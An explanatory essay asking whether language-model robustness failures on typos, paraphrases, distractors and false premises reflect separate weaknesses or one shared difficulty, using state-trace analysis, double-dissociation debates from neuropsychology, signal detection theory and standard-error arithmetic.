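# Are robustness failures in language models separate weaknesses or one shared difficulty?

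## The question and its terms

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Researchers usually grade them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A good benchmark score doesn't show whether a model will still answer correctly when someone misspells a word in the question or adds an irrelevant sentence. Robustness research studies how well models handle such changes. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) write that a robust model has to withstand noise, rewording, missing information and deliberate attacks, among other things. They describe robustness as a collection of related capabilities rather than one property, though this is harder to establish than it sounds.

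Suppose two models answer 50 ordinary questions, then the same 50 with typing errors added, then 50 versions that rest on a false assumption.

| | Original questions | With typos | With a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 47 right (94%) | 45 right (90%) | 31 right (62%) |
| Model B | 45 right (90%) | 42 right (84%) | 35 right (70%) |

Model A does better on typos and model B does better on false premises. Perhaps these are two different skills, and each model is weaker in one of them. Or perhaps the models are about equally able, false premises are harder than typos for both, and the switch in their order is an accident, because it rests on three questions in one column and four in the other. If both columns rose with a single underlying quantity and nothing else, the true scores could not change order, as a short proof in the psychology paper *A theory of visibility measures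 in the dissociation paradigm* shows. Anyone who denies that there are two skills must therefore attribute the switch to chance or to the way researchers built and marked the test.

Real results show the same pattern, sometimes with much wider gaps. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, gave four models altered versions of 100 grade-school mathematics problems. On problems with misspellings and other noise, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini scored 0.853 and Microsoft's small phi4-mini scored 0.472. On problems padded with extra material on the same topic, phi4-mini scored higher, 0.776 to 0.648. These scores are weighted accuracies in which heavily altered items count for more. Oddly, phi4-mini also scored higher on the padded problems than on the unaltered ones, where it scored 0.723. This is a reason to check how the test set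 was made before treating the scores as a profile of skills.

### Altered questions and how to score them

A *perturbation* is a change to a question that is meant to leave the correct answer knowable. An *adversarial benchmark* is a test set that researchers build or alter to provoke errors that ordinary test questions do not. A *subtype* is a group of items in such a benchmark that share one kind of perturbation or trap. Four subtypes come up often, and the examples below apply them to the question "In which year did Neil Armstrong walk on the Moon?"

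| Subtype | Example item | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | In which yaer did Niel Armstrong walk on the Moon? | 1969 |
| Paraphrase | What was the year of Neil Armstrong's Moon walk? | 1969 |
| Distractor | Neil Armstrong was born in Ohio in 1930. In which year did he walk on the Moon? | 1969 |
| False premise | In which year did Neil Armstrong walk on Mars? | He never did |

Typos, paraphrasing and distractors can each lower a model's accuracy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapped two neighbouring letters in one word out of ten. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 84.5% to 56.9%. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models scored lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*,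 added an irrelevant passage to each of 60 graduate economics problems, and the chance of a correct answer across 38 models dropped by 12.3 percentage points.

False premises differ slightly from other edits because they change what a good response looks like. A model passes by pointing out the mistake. People also include false premises by accident. *MultiHoax* (2025) gives the example of a Reddit user who asked how power plants store current, which the plants do not do.

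The word "intends" in "intends the correct answer to stay knowable" matters because the intention sometimes fails. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites a check of several automatic perturbation methods in which many of the altered items no longer had their original answer, or left human raters in disagreement about the answer. A model that responds sensibly to such an item can be marked wrong, so a subtype with many of these items will make that model look weak.

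The *robustness drop* is a model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on the perturbed ones. In the invented table, model A drops 4 points on typos and 32 on false premises, and model B drops 6 and 20. A *reversal* occurs when model A scores above model B on one subtype and below it on another. Reversals are defined by scores, and comparing drops can give a different result. In Zhu and colleagues' results on GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored above Gemma-2-9B when filler such as "um" was inserted (84.0% against 80.2%) and slightly below it when letters were swapped (56.9% against 58.6%), which is a reversal. But Qwen started higher, at 84.5% against 80.4%, and lost more than Gemma under both changes. Measured by drops, Gemma is the more robust model under both changes on that benchmark, so there is no reversal.

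### Two explanations

Two ideas from educational testing make the rival explanations easier to state. A model's *ability* is how hard a problem it can usually solve. A problem's *difficulty* is how much ability a model needs to usually solve it. The more a model's ability exceeds a problem's difficulty, the more likely the model is to answer correctly. In Akimitsu's results on the unaltered problems, the strongest model was right 83.4% of the time and the weakest 27.4%, while the easiest problem drew correct answers on 98.7% of attempts and the hardest on 0.3%. These percentages only roughly measure ability and difficulty, since a model's percentage depends on which problems it was given and a problem's percentage depends on which models tried it.

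According to the *shared-difficulty explanation*, one ability per model and one difficulty per item account for failures on all subtypes. A typo or a false premise makes a question harder by an amount that depends on the item, not the model. A strong model can still answer the harder question, while a weak one that was already near its limit fails. On this view, subtypes differ only in how much difficulty they add. Results can still look uneven, because two models may score far apart on questions of medium difficulty and nearly the same on very easy or very hard ones. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a model's performance as a curve over difficulty for a similar reason, since a benchmark with few questions in one range of difficulty can miss a real improvement there.

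Several results fit this picture. Akimitsu's irrelevant passages lowered the accuracy of 37 of the 38 models, and the exception gained only 0.2 points. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which tests models that call on outside software, corrupting what the software returned caused the largest drop for every model. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that robustness to paraphrase typically rises with a model's size, though gaps remain, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that a range of models made remarkably consistent errors on everyday reasoning problems. Such consistency doesn't rule out separate weaknesses, though, because models that learned from similar text by similar methods could all have the same set of them, and the same subtype would then be worst for every model.

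According to the *modular explanation*, subtypes fail through distinct causes that can vary, break or be repaired separately. The first argument for it is that different kinds of item make different demands on a model. Models read text as tokens, which are often whole common words. Zhu and colleagues trace much of the damage from typos to the way a misspelling splits a familiar word into rare tokens, which then draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention (the internal weighting of how much each part of the text influences the rest). Filler words lengthen the question without splitting words, and they do little harm. The question about Armstrong on Mars contains no misspelling, so such splitting cannot explain a failure on it. To answer it correctly, a model has to compare the question's assumption with what it has learned and then contradict the person asking.

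A defender of shared difficulty can accept these differences and reply that they matter only at the start. On this view, any disturbance reduces the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, and questions where the lead was small go wrong first. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. In two models, the size of that lead before the question was rewritten, together with two measures of internal change, predicted failures on kinds of rewrite that the researchers had not used to fit their predictor. They also warn that this does not prove that the underlying circuits are the same. The common cause could lie further back, in the models' design and training. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, attribute a variety of unstable behaviour to features that most of these models share, such as the attention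 mechanism and training on next-word prediction.

Intermediate answers are also possible. One broad ability, which statisticians call a general factor, might explain most of the differences between models, with smaller differences specific to particular subtypes.

### Three strengths of the modular claim

"Modular" can mean at least three things here, and it is easy to take evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

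The most modest claim, the *dimensional claim*, is that one score per model is not enough to predict how models will do on every subtype, so the results need more than one dimension. A reversal that held up over many questions and repeated tests would support this claim.

The *component claim* is that typo failures and false-premise failures involve different internal parts of a model. Test scores cannot settle this because, as *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out, two perturbations can change a model's output in similar ways while disrupting different components.

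The *repair claim* is that somebody can fix one kind of failure without changing the other. Sternberg (1999) uses a similar idea in psychology, treating parts of a mental process as modules if they can be modified separately. As evidence, he asks for one factor that changes part A but not part B, and another that changes B but not A. None of the three claims needs the stricter notion of a module associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* describes as a system that cannot draw on information stored elsewhere while it processes an input.

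The dimensional claim does not entail the component claim. For example, Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged a very small neural network that had learned to read concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and depended less on the feed-forward connections, which carry activity straight through. Damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. Someone who saw only the scores of the two damaged networks would find a reversal and, by the usual reasoning in neuropsychology, infer separate modules for concrete and abstract words. The network has two distinguishable sets of connections, but neither is dedicated to one type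 of word, because both types use both sets in different proportions.

The dimensional claim also does not entail the repair claim. Suppose model A does badly on false premises because its training data contained little text in which people correct one another, and model B does badly on typos because its training data contained little misspelt text. Describing their scores requires two dimensions. Yet training model A to examine questions more closely might also improve its handling of typos, or make it worse at ordinary questions, and nobody could tell which from the table of scores. Separate components would not guarantee separate repairs either, because further training can adjust the whole network at once.

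### What depends on the answer

Many evaluations report robustness as a single figure. Golsefid notes that HELM, a widely used suite of tests, includes it as one of seven metrics. In the invented table, the two perturbed columns average 76% for model A and 77% for model B. If the benchmark had contained twice as many typo items, model A would have led by 80.7% to 79.3%. If the shared-difficulty explanation is right, the models are nearly equal, the change in ranking is noise, and one score with an accurate margin of error is a fair summary. The winner depends on the designer's choice of items if the dimensional claim is right. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) finds a similar dependence in MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, where many comparisons between models rest on a small subset of the material. MMLU does not test robustness, but its scores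 are averaged in the same way.

The two explanations also differ on how much can be learned about one subtype from a test on another. A bank might test a chatbot on misspelt queries and want to know how it will treat customers who are mistaken about their own contracts. The typo results are informative under shared difficulty, once the bank allows for false premises being harder, but may be of very little use under the modular explanation. Golsefid's data give some reason for caution about such inferences. On questions with no valid answer, a group that includes impossible premises, phi4-mini had the highest score of the four models (0.768) although it was the weakest on unaltered problems, while o4-mini, the strongest on unaltered problems, scored 0.695. Another language model marked those responses, and Golsefid acknowledges that it may have been biased, so the ranking is suggestive at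 best.

The question also matters for repair. If failures come from a general shortage of ability, making models more able should help everywhere, and developers need not address each subtype separately. However, Kumar and Mishra report in their survey that existing remedies often work only against the specific vulnerability they address. Remedies can also worsen performance outside their target. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares methods for getting models to challenge false premises. The methods that did better on questions with false premises tended to do worse on ordinary ones, mainly because of the fact-checking step. On a set of cancer questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, working without source documents, judged 96 of 100 false assumptions correctly but only 18 of 116 true ones. In a sample of 100 real user questions,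 about 13 contained a false premise, and when the researchers weighted the scores to match that share, simply asking the model to answer scored best.

A model like that has become more likely to object to assumptions, but no better at telling true ones from false ones. The same could be true of model B in the invented table. Its eight-point lead on false premises might come from objecting more often, and the table has no column that would show this.

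## What a reversal can and cannot prove

The shared-difficulty explanation leads to a strict prediction about reversals. To derive it, we represent each model's ability as a single number and assume that the model's expected scores on typo items and false-premise items both rise with that number. An expected score is the score a model would get over an unlimited supply of similar items, so luck doesn't affect it. Now suppose that model A has a higher expected score than model B on typo items.

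1. Typo scores rise with ability, so A must be abler than B. If B were as able as A, or abler, it would score at least as well on typos.
2. False-premise scores also rise with ability, so the abler model scores higher on false premises.
3. A therefore scores higher than B on false premises as well.

Under these assumptions, a model that outscores another on one subtype cannot score below it on a different subtype. A true reversal, meaning one in the expected scores, proves that at least one assumption is false.

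The argument holds even if false premises are far harder than typos and scores climb steeply with ability on one subtype and slowly on the other. Items within a subtype can also differ widely, because an average of rising curves also rises. If the extra difficulty of harder items is the same for every model, it cannot change the order of the models' expected scores. It can still lead to a reversal by chance, because it can squeeze two models' scores so close together that a few lucky answers put the weaker model ahead.

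The reversal in the invented table could be luck, because each column has only 50 questions. But even if the pattern survived a repeat of the test with thousands of questions, it would still be unclear how to interpret it.

### Where the argument comes from

Neuropsychologists study people with brain damage partly to find out how the undamaged mind divides its work. One of their main tools is the *double dissociation*, in which one patient is impaired on task 1 but not on task 2 and another patient shows the opposite pattern. Bullinaria describes a classic pair in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. One patient, KT, could read all the regular and invented words in a test but only 47% of the irregular ones. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Researchers have taken such cases to imply that reading uses two modules, one that applies spelling rules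 and one that looks up whole words.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. They proposed that psychologists instead look for a *reversed association*, which is any non-monotonic relation between two tasks, meaning one that rises in some places and falls in others. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, explain that in practice this requires finding one pair of conditions across which the two scores move in the same direction and another across which they move in opposite directions.

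Donald Bamber described a graphical method called *state-trace analysis* in 1979. To apply it to language models, a researcher can plot each model as a point, with its typo score on the horizontal axis and its false-premise score on the vertical axis. If one ability drives both scores upwards, all the points lie on a single rising curve. A reversal is a pair of points where one is to the right of and below the other.

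Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, give the algebra and credit this part to Dunn and Kirsner. Here θ is ability, g₁(θ) is the typo score and g₂(θ) is the false-premise score. Since g₁ always rises with ability, no two abilities give the same typo score, so the typo score determines θ. That θ determines the false-premise score through g₂, so the false-premise score is a function of the typo score. This function rises because θ rises with the typo score and g₂ rises with θ. The result holds whatever the exact shapes of g₁ and g₂, as long as both always rise.

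The same proof also shows that a plot without reversals can never rule out a single ability. A theory with one ability can fit any rising curve exactly, by taking the ability to be the typo score itself and using the curve to calculate the false-premise score. Such a plot can't rule out two abilities either, because a theory in which two quantities vary can produce any pattern of points, including a rising curve. Suppose that coping with typos and questioning premises are unrelated skills, but that companies with more money train their models better in both. The models would then line up along a rising curve with no reversals. Finding a reversal is therefore much more informative than failing to find one.

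Scoring models on more subtypes makes it possible to distinguish larger numbers of varying quantities. With only two scores for each model, a researcher can't tell two varying quantities from three, since the points can fill an area in either case. Ashby and Bamber show that with three scores, one varying quantity confines the points to a curve, two confine them to a surface, and three or more let them fill a volume.

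### Drops can cross when scores do not

Researchers often compare robustness drops rather than scores, and the proof does not cover drops. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explains the difficulty with an imaginary memory experiment. People recall material after 5 seconds or 20 seconds under two conditions, and their recall falls by more in the second condition. This larger fall need not mean that they forget faster, because the experimenter is interested in the quality of the stored information, and the probability of a correct response need not be a linear measure of quality. Loftus drew four curves that might connect the two. Forgetting is faster in the second condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under another, and slower in the second condition under the last. If we know only that probability rises with quality, only a crossover, where the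 order of the scores themselves changes, has a clear interpretation.

The same confusion can arise with two language models. Suppose the chance of a correct answer follows the S-shaped logistic curve 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), which gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. The original questions have difficulty 0. Typos raise it to 1 and false premises to 5.

| | Original | Typos | Drop | False premises | Drop |
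|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (ability 1) | 73% | 50% | 23 points | 2% | 71 points |
| Stronger model (ability 3) | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 12% | 83 points |

One ability generated every number in the table, and the stronger model is more accurate in every column. The drops in accuracy still make each model appear to have its own weakness, because the weaker model loses more points to typos and the stronger model loses more to false premises. The weaker model loses fewer points to false premises because its accuracy was already lower without them.

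This happens because each drop is largest at an intermediate ability. A very weak model scores too low to drop much, and a very strong model gets almost everything right despite the added difficulty. With these difficulties, the typo drop is largest at an ability of 0.5 and the false-premise drop at 2.5. Between those abilities, the typo drop shrinks as ability increases, while the false-premise drop grows.

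Which model seems more robust depends on the unit used to measure the loss. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong), both models lose 1 unit to typos and 5 to false premises, so they are equally robust. As a share of its original accuracy, the weaker model loses 32% to typos and 98% to false premises, while the stronger loses 8% and 87%, so the weaker model is more fragile in both cases. Log-odds give the tidiest answer only because the example assumes a logistic curve. Researchers rarely know the true curve for a real benchmark, and Loftus found that even knowing it is S-shaped does not make any more patterns interpretable.

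Psychologists have had to reconsider published findings for this reason. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* reports that many important dissociations depended heavily on assuming a linear relation between scores and the underlying quantity, and that they disappeared under state-trace analysis.

Plain scores can also cross in a misleading way. Suppose accuracy climbs steeply with ability on one subtype and gently on another. An able model might score 88% on the steep subtype and 73% on the gentle one, while a weak model scores 12% and 27%. The models do better on different subtypes, so their profiles seem to contrast, but the able model leads on both. This is therefore not a reversal, and a single ability is enough to explain it. Neuropsychologists call the pattern a *resource artefact*. Bullinaria explains that when two tasks draw on one resource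 in different ways, the task that a patient does better can depend on how much of the resource the damage has spared. It is safer to take one subtype at a time and compare the models' scores on it.

### A readiness to object

Scores can also reverse because one model objects to questions more readily than another. Suppose two models each give every question a suspicion value and object when it exceeds a threshold. For each type of question, the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on +1 for questions with a false premise and on −1 for sound questions. The models differ only in their thresholds.

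| | Flawed questions handled correctly | Sound questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model with threshold −0.5 | 93% | 69% |
| Model with threshold +0.5 | 69% | 93% |

The scores reverse by a wide margin, though both models are equally good at telling flawed questions from sound ones. The example comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can distinguish two kinds of thing from how much evidence they require before saying yes. The distance between the two averages measures the first of these, called discrimination, and it is two standard deviations for both models.

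The same reversal can occur between typos and false premises. Misspelt questions are usually sound, so a model with a low threshold for challenging questions gains on false premises but loses on typos whenever it treats a misspelling as a mistaken assumption. Someone comparing two models' scores on these tests might conclude that one tolerates bad spelling better and the other has better factual knowledge, even though the models don't differ in either ability.

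This case shows that the proof relied on an assumption that raising the shared quantity moves both scores in the same direction. Here only the threshold differs between the two models, but raising it improves one score and worsens the other. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that state-trace plots generalise a curve researchers already use to show the trade-off between catching real cases and avoiding false alarms, so they are well suited to displaying this pattern. Models with equal discrimination and different thresholds would all lie on one falling curve. If they also differed in discrimination, the points would spread over an area, and describing each model would take two numbers. The second dimension would be real, but it would describe a tendency to object rather than a second skill.

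Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looks like an extreme case. On Wang, Shwartz and Gonen's cancer questions, it rejected nearly all the false assumptions but also most of the true ones. If its judgements followed the bell-curve model, the averages for the two kinds of assumption were only about 0.7 standard deviations apart, and with a neutral threshold it would have judged roughly 64% of each kind correctly. On a benchmark containing only false premises, it would have scored 96%. To avoid this, a test needs a sound counterpart for each flawed question, so that researchers can estimate discrimination and threshold separately.

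### When abler models do worse

The proof also fails if abler models do worse on one of the subtypes. Researchers speak of *inverse scaling* when larger models score lower than smaller ones on a task. Size and ability are different things, but they often increase together. As an illustration, suppose that a subtype consists of famous quotations with one word changed, and that the task is to repeat the altered version exactly. A model that has learned the originals well may be more likely to restore the familiar word. If typo scores rise with ability and quotation scores fall, three models might look like this:

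| Ability | Typos | Altered quotations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 12% |

Every pair of models in this table shows a reversal, and one ability accounts for all of them. In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, Henson (2011) explains more generally that a single module can produce a crossover when one measurement rises with the module's output and the other falls.

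How much a reversal proves therefore depends on what a researcher already knows about the direction of the scores. Kadlec and van Rooij work through the possibilities. If both scores are known to rise with the underlying quantity, two models that rank in opposite order on the two subtypes are enough to refute a single process. If each score moves steadily in one direction but that direction is unknown, the researcher also needs a pair of models that rank in the same order on both subtypes. For example, if the last figure in the table were 60% instead of 12%, the strongest model would beat the middle one on both subtypes, while the middle and weakest models would still each lead on one. No single quantity could account for that pattern if each score only rises or only falls with it.

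A single underlying ability can produce a reversed association if one of the scores rises and then falls as the ability grows. Kadlec and van Rooij give a case in which two processes contribute to a task but the first completely determines the second. If the first has strength p, the second contributes −p², and the score is p − p². In a language model, p might stand for an ability that helps with understanding the question but also strengthens a harmful habit, with the harm growing faster than the benefit once p exceeds 0.5. For three models with p equal to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, the scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.16. Suppose that the score on another subtype is p. The first two models then come in the same order on both subtypes and the last two come in opposite orders, which is a reversed association, even though p alone determines both scores. Kadlec and van Rooij use the example to correct Dunn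 and Kirsner, who had claimed that a reversed association requires processes that are independent of each other.

Humps like this also occur in established theories. Ashby and Bamber discuss a model of how people sort objects into categories, in which the share of attention given to a particular feature can vary. If only that feature matters, more attention to it always improves performance. If two features matter equally, performance is best when attention is evenly divided between them and worsens as the split becomes less even. Varying attention alone therefore produces a plot that rises and then falls.

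For this reason, Ashby and Bamber think it is a mistake to treat every departure from a rising curve as evidence of a second quantity. They would rather ask whether the points lie on a single curve of any shape or spread out over an area. This is a better question, but answering it takes much more data. With only a few points, a bent curve and two separate curves can look alike, and telling them apart requires showing that no points fall in the gap. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* acknowledges that if the relation between two scores is not monotonic, either there are at least two underlying variables or the assumption that each score is monotonic was wrong.

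An independent measure of ability helps decide between these. If scores on a subtype fall steadily as accuracy on unaltered questions rises, a single ability is enough to predict reversals between that subtype and ordinary ones. The contrast between phi4-mini's results on unaltered problems and on questions with no valid answer suggests such a trend, but Golsefid tested only four models and used a marker that may be biased, so these results can't establish it.

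### Two dimensions need not be two modules

Suppose a reversal holds up after researchers have used many questions, compared scores rather than drops, measured each model's readiness to object, and found good evidence that both scores rise with ability. The dimensional claim is then secure, because one number per model is not enough. The component claim, that different internal parts are responsible, still does not follow.

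Ashby and Bamber illustrate the gap with a cannon. An experimenter varies the barrel's angle, the amount of gunpowder and the ball's weight, and records the ball's greatest height, its time in the air and the distance it travels. Two numbers, the ball's forward and upward speeds as it leaves the barrel, are enough to calculate all three results. Three people could still disagree about how many processes are at work. The first says one, because Newton's laws explain the entire flight. The second says two, because powder and weight determine the ball's speed while the barrel determines its direction. The third also says two, but means vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it does not. All three accept the same measurements, so more measurements of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

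Ashby and Bamber propose a definition that makes the question answerable. Two tasks depend on a single system if every change to an underlying quantity that affects performance on one also affects performance on the other. If some changes affect only one task, there are multiple systems. By this definition, the standard form of signal detection theory describes a single system, although it has two quantities, discrimination and threshold. They concede that some people would still call perceiving and deciding separate processes. The definition resembles the repair claim more than the dimensional one, because applying it requires changing something and seeing what else changes. A table of scores from finished models does not allow this.

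Simulated brain damage supports the same caution. Psychologists train connectionist networks, which are made of simple units that pass signals along weighted connections, on tasks such as reading and then damage them. The network in *Double dissociation without modularity* had no separate module for concrete or abstract words, and even random damage to a single pathway could impair either kind. Chance plays an even larger role in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, which describes a network with one route and one mechanism. That network's performance formed a bell curve, and the apparent double dissociations were the extreme cases at either end. Anyone who tests dozens of language models on many subtypes and reports the most lopsided pair also risks mistaking chance extremes for a double dissociation.

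A single process can also look like two when it handles two kinds of content. In short-term memory experiments, tapping a pattern tends to disrupt memory for locations, while repeating words aloud disrupts memory for verbal material. Many psychologists explain this by separate verbal and spatial stores. Poirier, Yearsley and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, fitted a model without separate stores to a double dissociation of this kind. In their model, each memory is a list of features, and new material overwrites the features it shares with old material. Tapping shares more features with locations than with words, so it disrupts memory for locations more. The model reproduced the results well. Typos and false premises could likewise disrupt a single process in a language model while affecting different information, and two models could differ in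 how well they encode each kind.

The results of simulated damage are themselves fragile. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) re-examined a network that names animals and man-made objects. Earlier researchers had reported that cutting the network's connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to them impaired animal names more. They had linked the two kinds of damage to two brain diseases. Guest and colleagues reproduced this pattern with one set of training items, but with the items from an older version of the model, cutting connections impaired object names more than animal names. They traced the difference to statistics of the training items, including how many features each category had on average and which features tended to occur together. In another network, which carries out routine sequences of actions, nearly all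 forms of damage had equivalent effects.

The first network is the more worrying precedent for language models because the direction of its dissociation changed with the training items while its architecture stayed the same. A reversal between two language models could likewise come from differences in their training text, even if they shared a design. Comparing separately trained models is also less direct evidence of internal structure than comparing patients, because neuropsychologists assume that their patients' minds worked in much the same way before the damage. Disabling parts of a single language model would be closer to studying brain damage. Even then, a failure would not show that the disabled part contains the ability. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) observe in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* that damaging one part of the brain can disrupt a function that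 depends on a larger network.

### The case for double dissociations

Some researchers think critics have made too much of these networks. Several early networks that showed double dissociations were very small, and Bullinaria argues that their individual units acted as modules. In earlier work with Nick Chater on networks that spread their processing over many units, Bullinaria had found dissociations in only one direction, with items that followed a regular pattern surviving damage better than exceptions. Bullinaria regards the conflict with Plaut's result as mostly a difference in terminology. However, Bullinaria also obtained a strong double dissociation from overall damage to a network without modules, which limits this position. The damage separated common irregular items from rare regular ones. This can happen because frequency and regularity each help a network learn an item and make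 it harder to lose.

Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) expected the behaviour of a damaged system to remain informative about how it works, even if the boundaries between its modules are blurred. Their evidence came from connectionist models with such boundaries, which simulate two parts of the spelling process. In their view, a theory of spelling still has to reproduce the particular errors that patients make, whether or not it contains modules.

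Double dissociations can also refute theories without identifying a replacement. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* defends their use in research on visual awareness for this reason. In an experiment it describes, 24 observers saw a square or diamond followed by a second shape that partly masked it. As the interval between the shapes grew, the observers became worse on average at identifying the first shape. But when the two shapes differed, the observers became more likely to report seeing one rotate into the other. This result rules out any theory in which a single level of awareness raises both identification accuracy and reports of rotation, without settling how many modules vision has.

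Chater is less sympathetic to the method but reaches a compatible position. Chater argues that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, is not a reliable way to uncover the structure of the mind, and that psychologists should judge each case on its merits alongside other evidence. Some one-sided dissociations are hard to explain with particular theories. For example, patients like WB, who can read whole words but not invented ones, are hard to account for with certain connectionist models of reading, even without a patient who shows the opposite pattern.

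A reversal between language models is most useful as evidence against a theory that makes a definite prediction. Suppose someone claims that typos and false premises cause errors only by reducing the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, and that each kind of change reduces it by the same amount in every model. Two models with the same leads on the original questions should then match each other's failure rates on typos and on false premises. If one model repeatedly did better on typos and the other on false premises, the claim would be wrong, even if both kinds of failure involved the same parts of the model.

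## Reversals produced by chance and by measurement

In the invented table, model A leads on typos by three questions and model B leads on false premises by four. Statisticians judge whether such gaps could be luck by using the standard error, which is roughly how far a result typically falls from its long-run value. For one model's score on n questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the chance of a correct answer. With 50 questions and p near 50%, that is about 7 points. Chance affects both models' scores, so the standard error of the difference between them is larger, about 10 points. The invented scores are further from 50%, which makes the standard errors smaller. The typo gap is 6 points with a standard error of 6.7, and the false-premise gap is 8 points with a standard error of 9.4, so both gaps are smaller than one standard error.

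These figures treat the two models' results as unrelated. Models usually answer the same questions, and a question that both get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the gap. If two equally accurate models disagree on 30% of the questions, instead of the 50% expected by chance, the standard error falls from 10 points to 7.7. Asking four times as many questions halves the standard error. Asking the same 50 again reduces it much less, because repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck of which questions the researchers chose. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models support second-language teaching, scored each of its 1,000 tasks in three separate runs, and differences between tasks still accounted for 85–92% of the variance behind each model's margin of error.

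### Searching a large table

The risk grows when a researcher searches a large table for the most striking reversal. Twenty models form 190 pairs and ten subtypes form 45 pairs, so a reversal could appear in 190 × 45 = 8,550 places. Suppose that all the models are equally good, that each subtype has its own questions, and that the researcher counts a gap only if equal models would produce one at least that large, in that direction, no more than 5% of the time. The chance that model A beats model B by that much on one subtype and B beats A by that much on the other is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The opposite pattern is equally likely, which makes 0.5% in total. The researcher should therefore expect about 43 false reversals in which both gaps look statistically significant.

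Unequal models can produce even more false reversals. Suppose five subtypes clearly separate every pair of models, while the other five are so hard that all the models are tied. The stronger model of each pair is certain to lead on the first five, and the weaker one has a 5% chance of a significant lead on each of the others. The expected number of false reversals is 190 × 5 × 5 × 0.05, or about 238, even though one ability explains every real difference.

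The simplest way to guard against chance reversals is to retest the models on new questions. If all the models are equal, each of the 43 reversals has a 0.25% chance of appearing again in the same direction, so probably none will. About 12 of the 238 would reappear, because only the result on the tied subtype has to recur by chance. Another set of new questions would probably remove those too.

Real scores from *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) show the difference sample size makes. The study tested seven models on ten sets of tasks that required using software tools that sometimes failed. Each set covers an area of work rather than a kind of perturbation, but the same arithmetic applies. The standard errors below treat the two models' results as independent.

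| Models compared | Task set | Scores with failing tools | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | Airline, 50 tasks | 52.0% and 38.0% | +14.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | Retail, 473 tasks | 25.2% and 41.9% | −16.7 | 3.0 |
| GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B | Telecom, 114 tasks | 68.4% and 25.4% | +43.0 | 6.0 |
| GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B | Retail, 473 tasks | 43.8% and 58.8% | −15.0 | 3.2 |

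The first reversal is probably luck, because Qwen3-4B's lead on the airline tasks is only 1.4 standard errors and Qwen3-8B scored higher on all three of the other airline sets, which have 76 to 254 tasks each. Chance does not plausibly explain the second reversal, between GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B. But tool failures didn't create GLM-4.7's lead on telecom, since it already led by 53 points when the tools worked. On the retail tasks, the two models tied at 72.7% with working tools, and Qwen3-235B led only when tools failed.

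Chen and colleagues estimate the noise in their smallest sets, which have 50 to 114 tasks, at about 5 to 7 points. This is close to the standard error of a single score. The larger figures in the table are the ones to use for comparing two models.

### Faults that more questions will not remove

Sampling error shrinks as a test grows, but a fault in the marking can produce the same false reversal however many questions there are.

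When models score near the bottom or top of the scale, a few lucky answers can decide their order. On the smallest of the three other airline sets, with failing tools, Qwen3-4B completed 6 of 76 tasks and Qwen3-8B completed 9. Near the top, the few remaining errors may be in the answer key, in which case the higher-scoring model is the one whose answers match the key's mistakes. A researcher can check for these problems by comparing the scores with what guessing would achieve and with the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Adding easier or harder questions of the same subtype then moves the models towards the middle of the scale, where a real reversal should remain.

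False differences can also come from the program that extracts a model's final answer from its response. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and found, in a side experiment, that a faulty text-matching rule had created a false gap of 48 points. Comparing the raw responses with their scores exposed the error. Even without such an error, replacing the study's main scoring method with a rule that looked for typical refusal words would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

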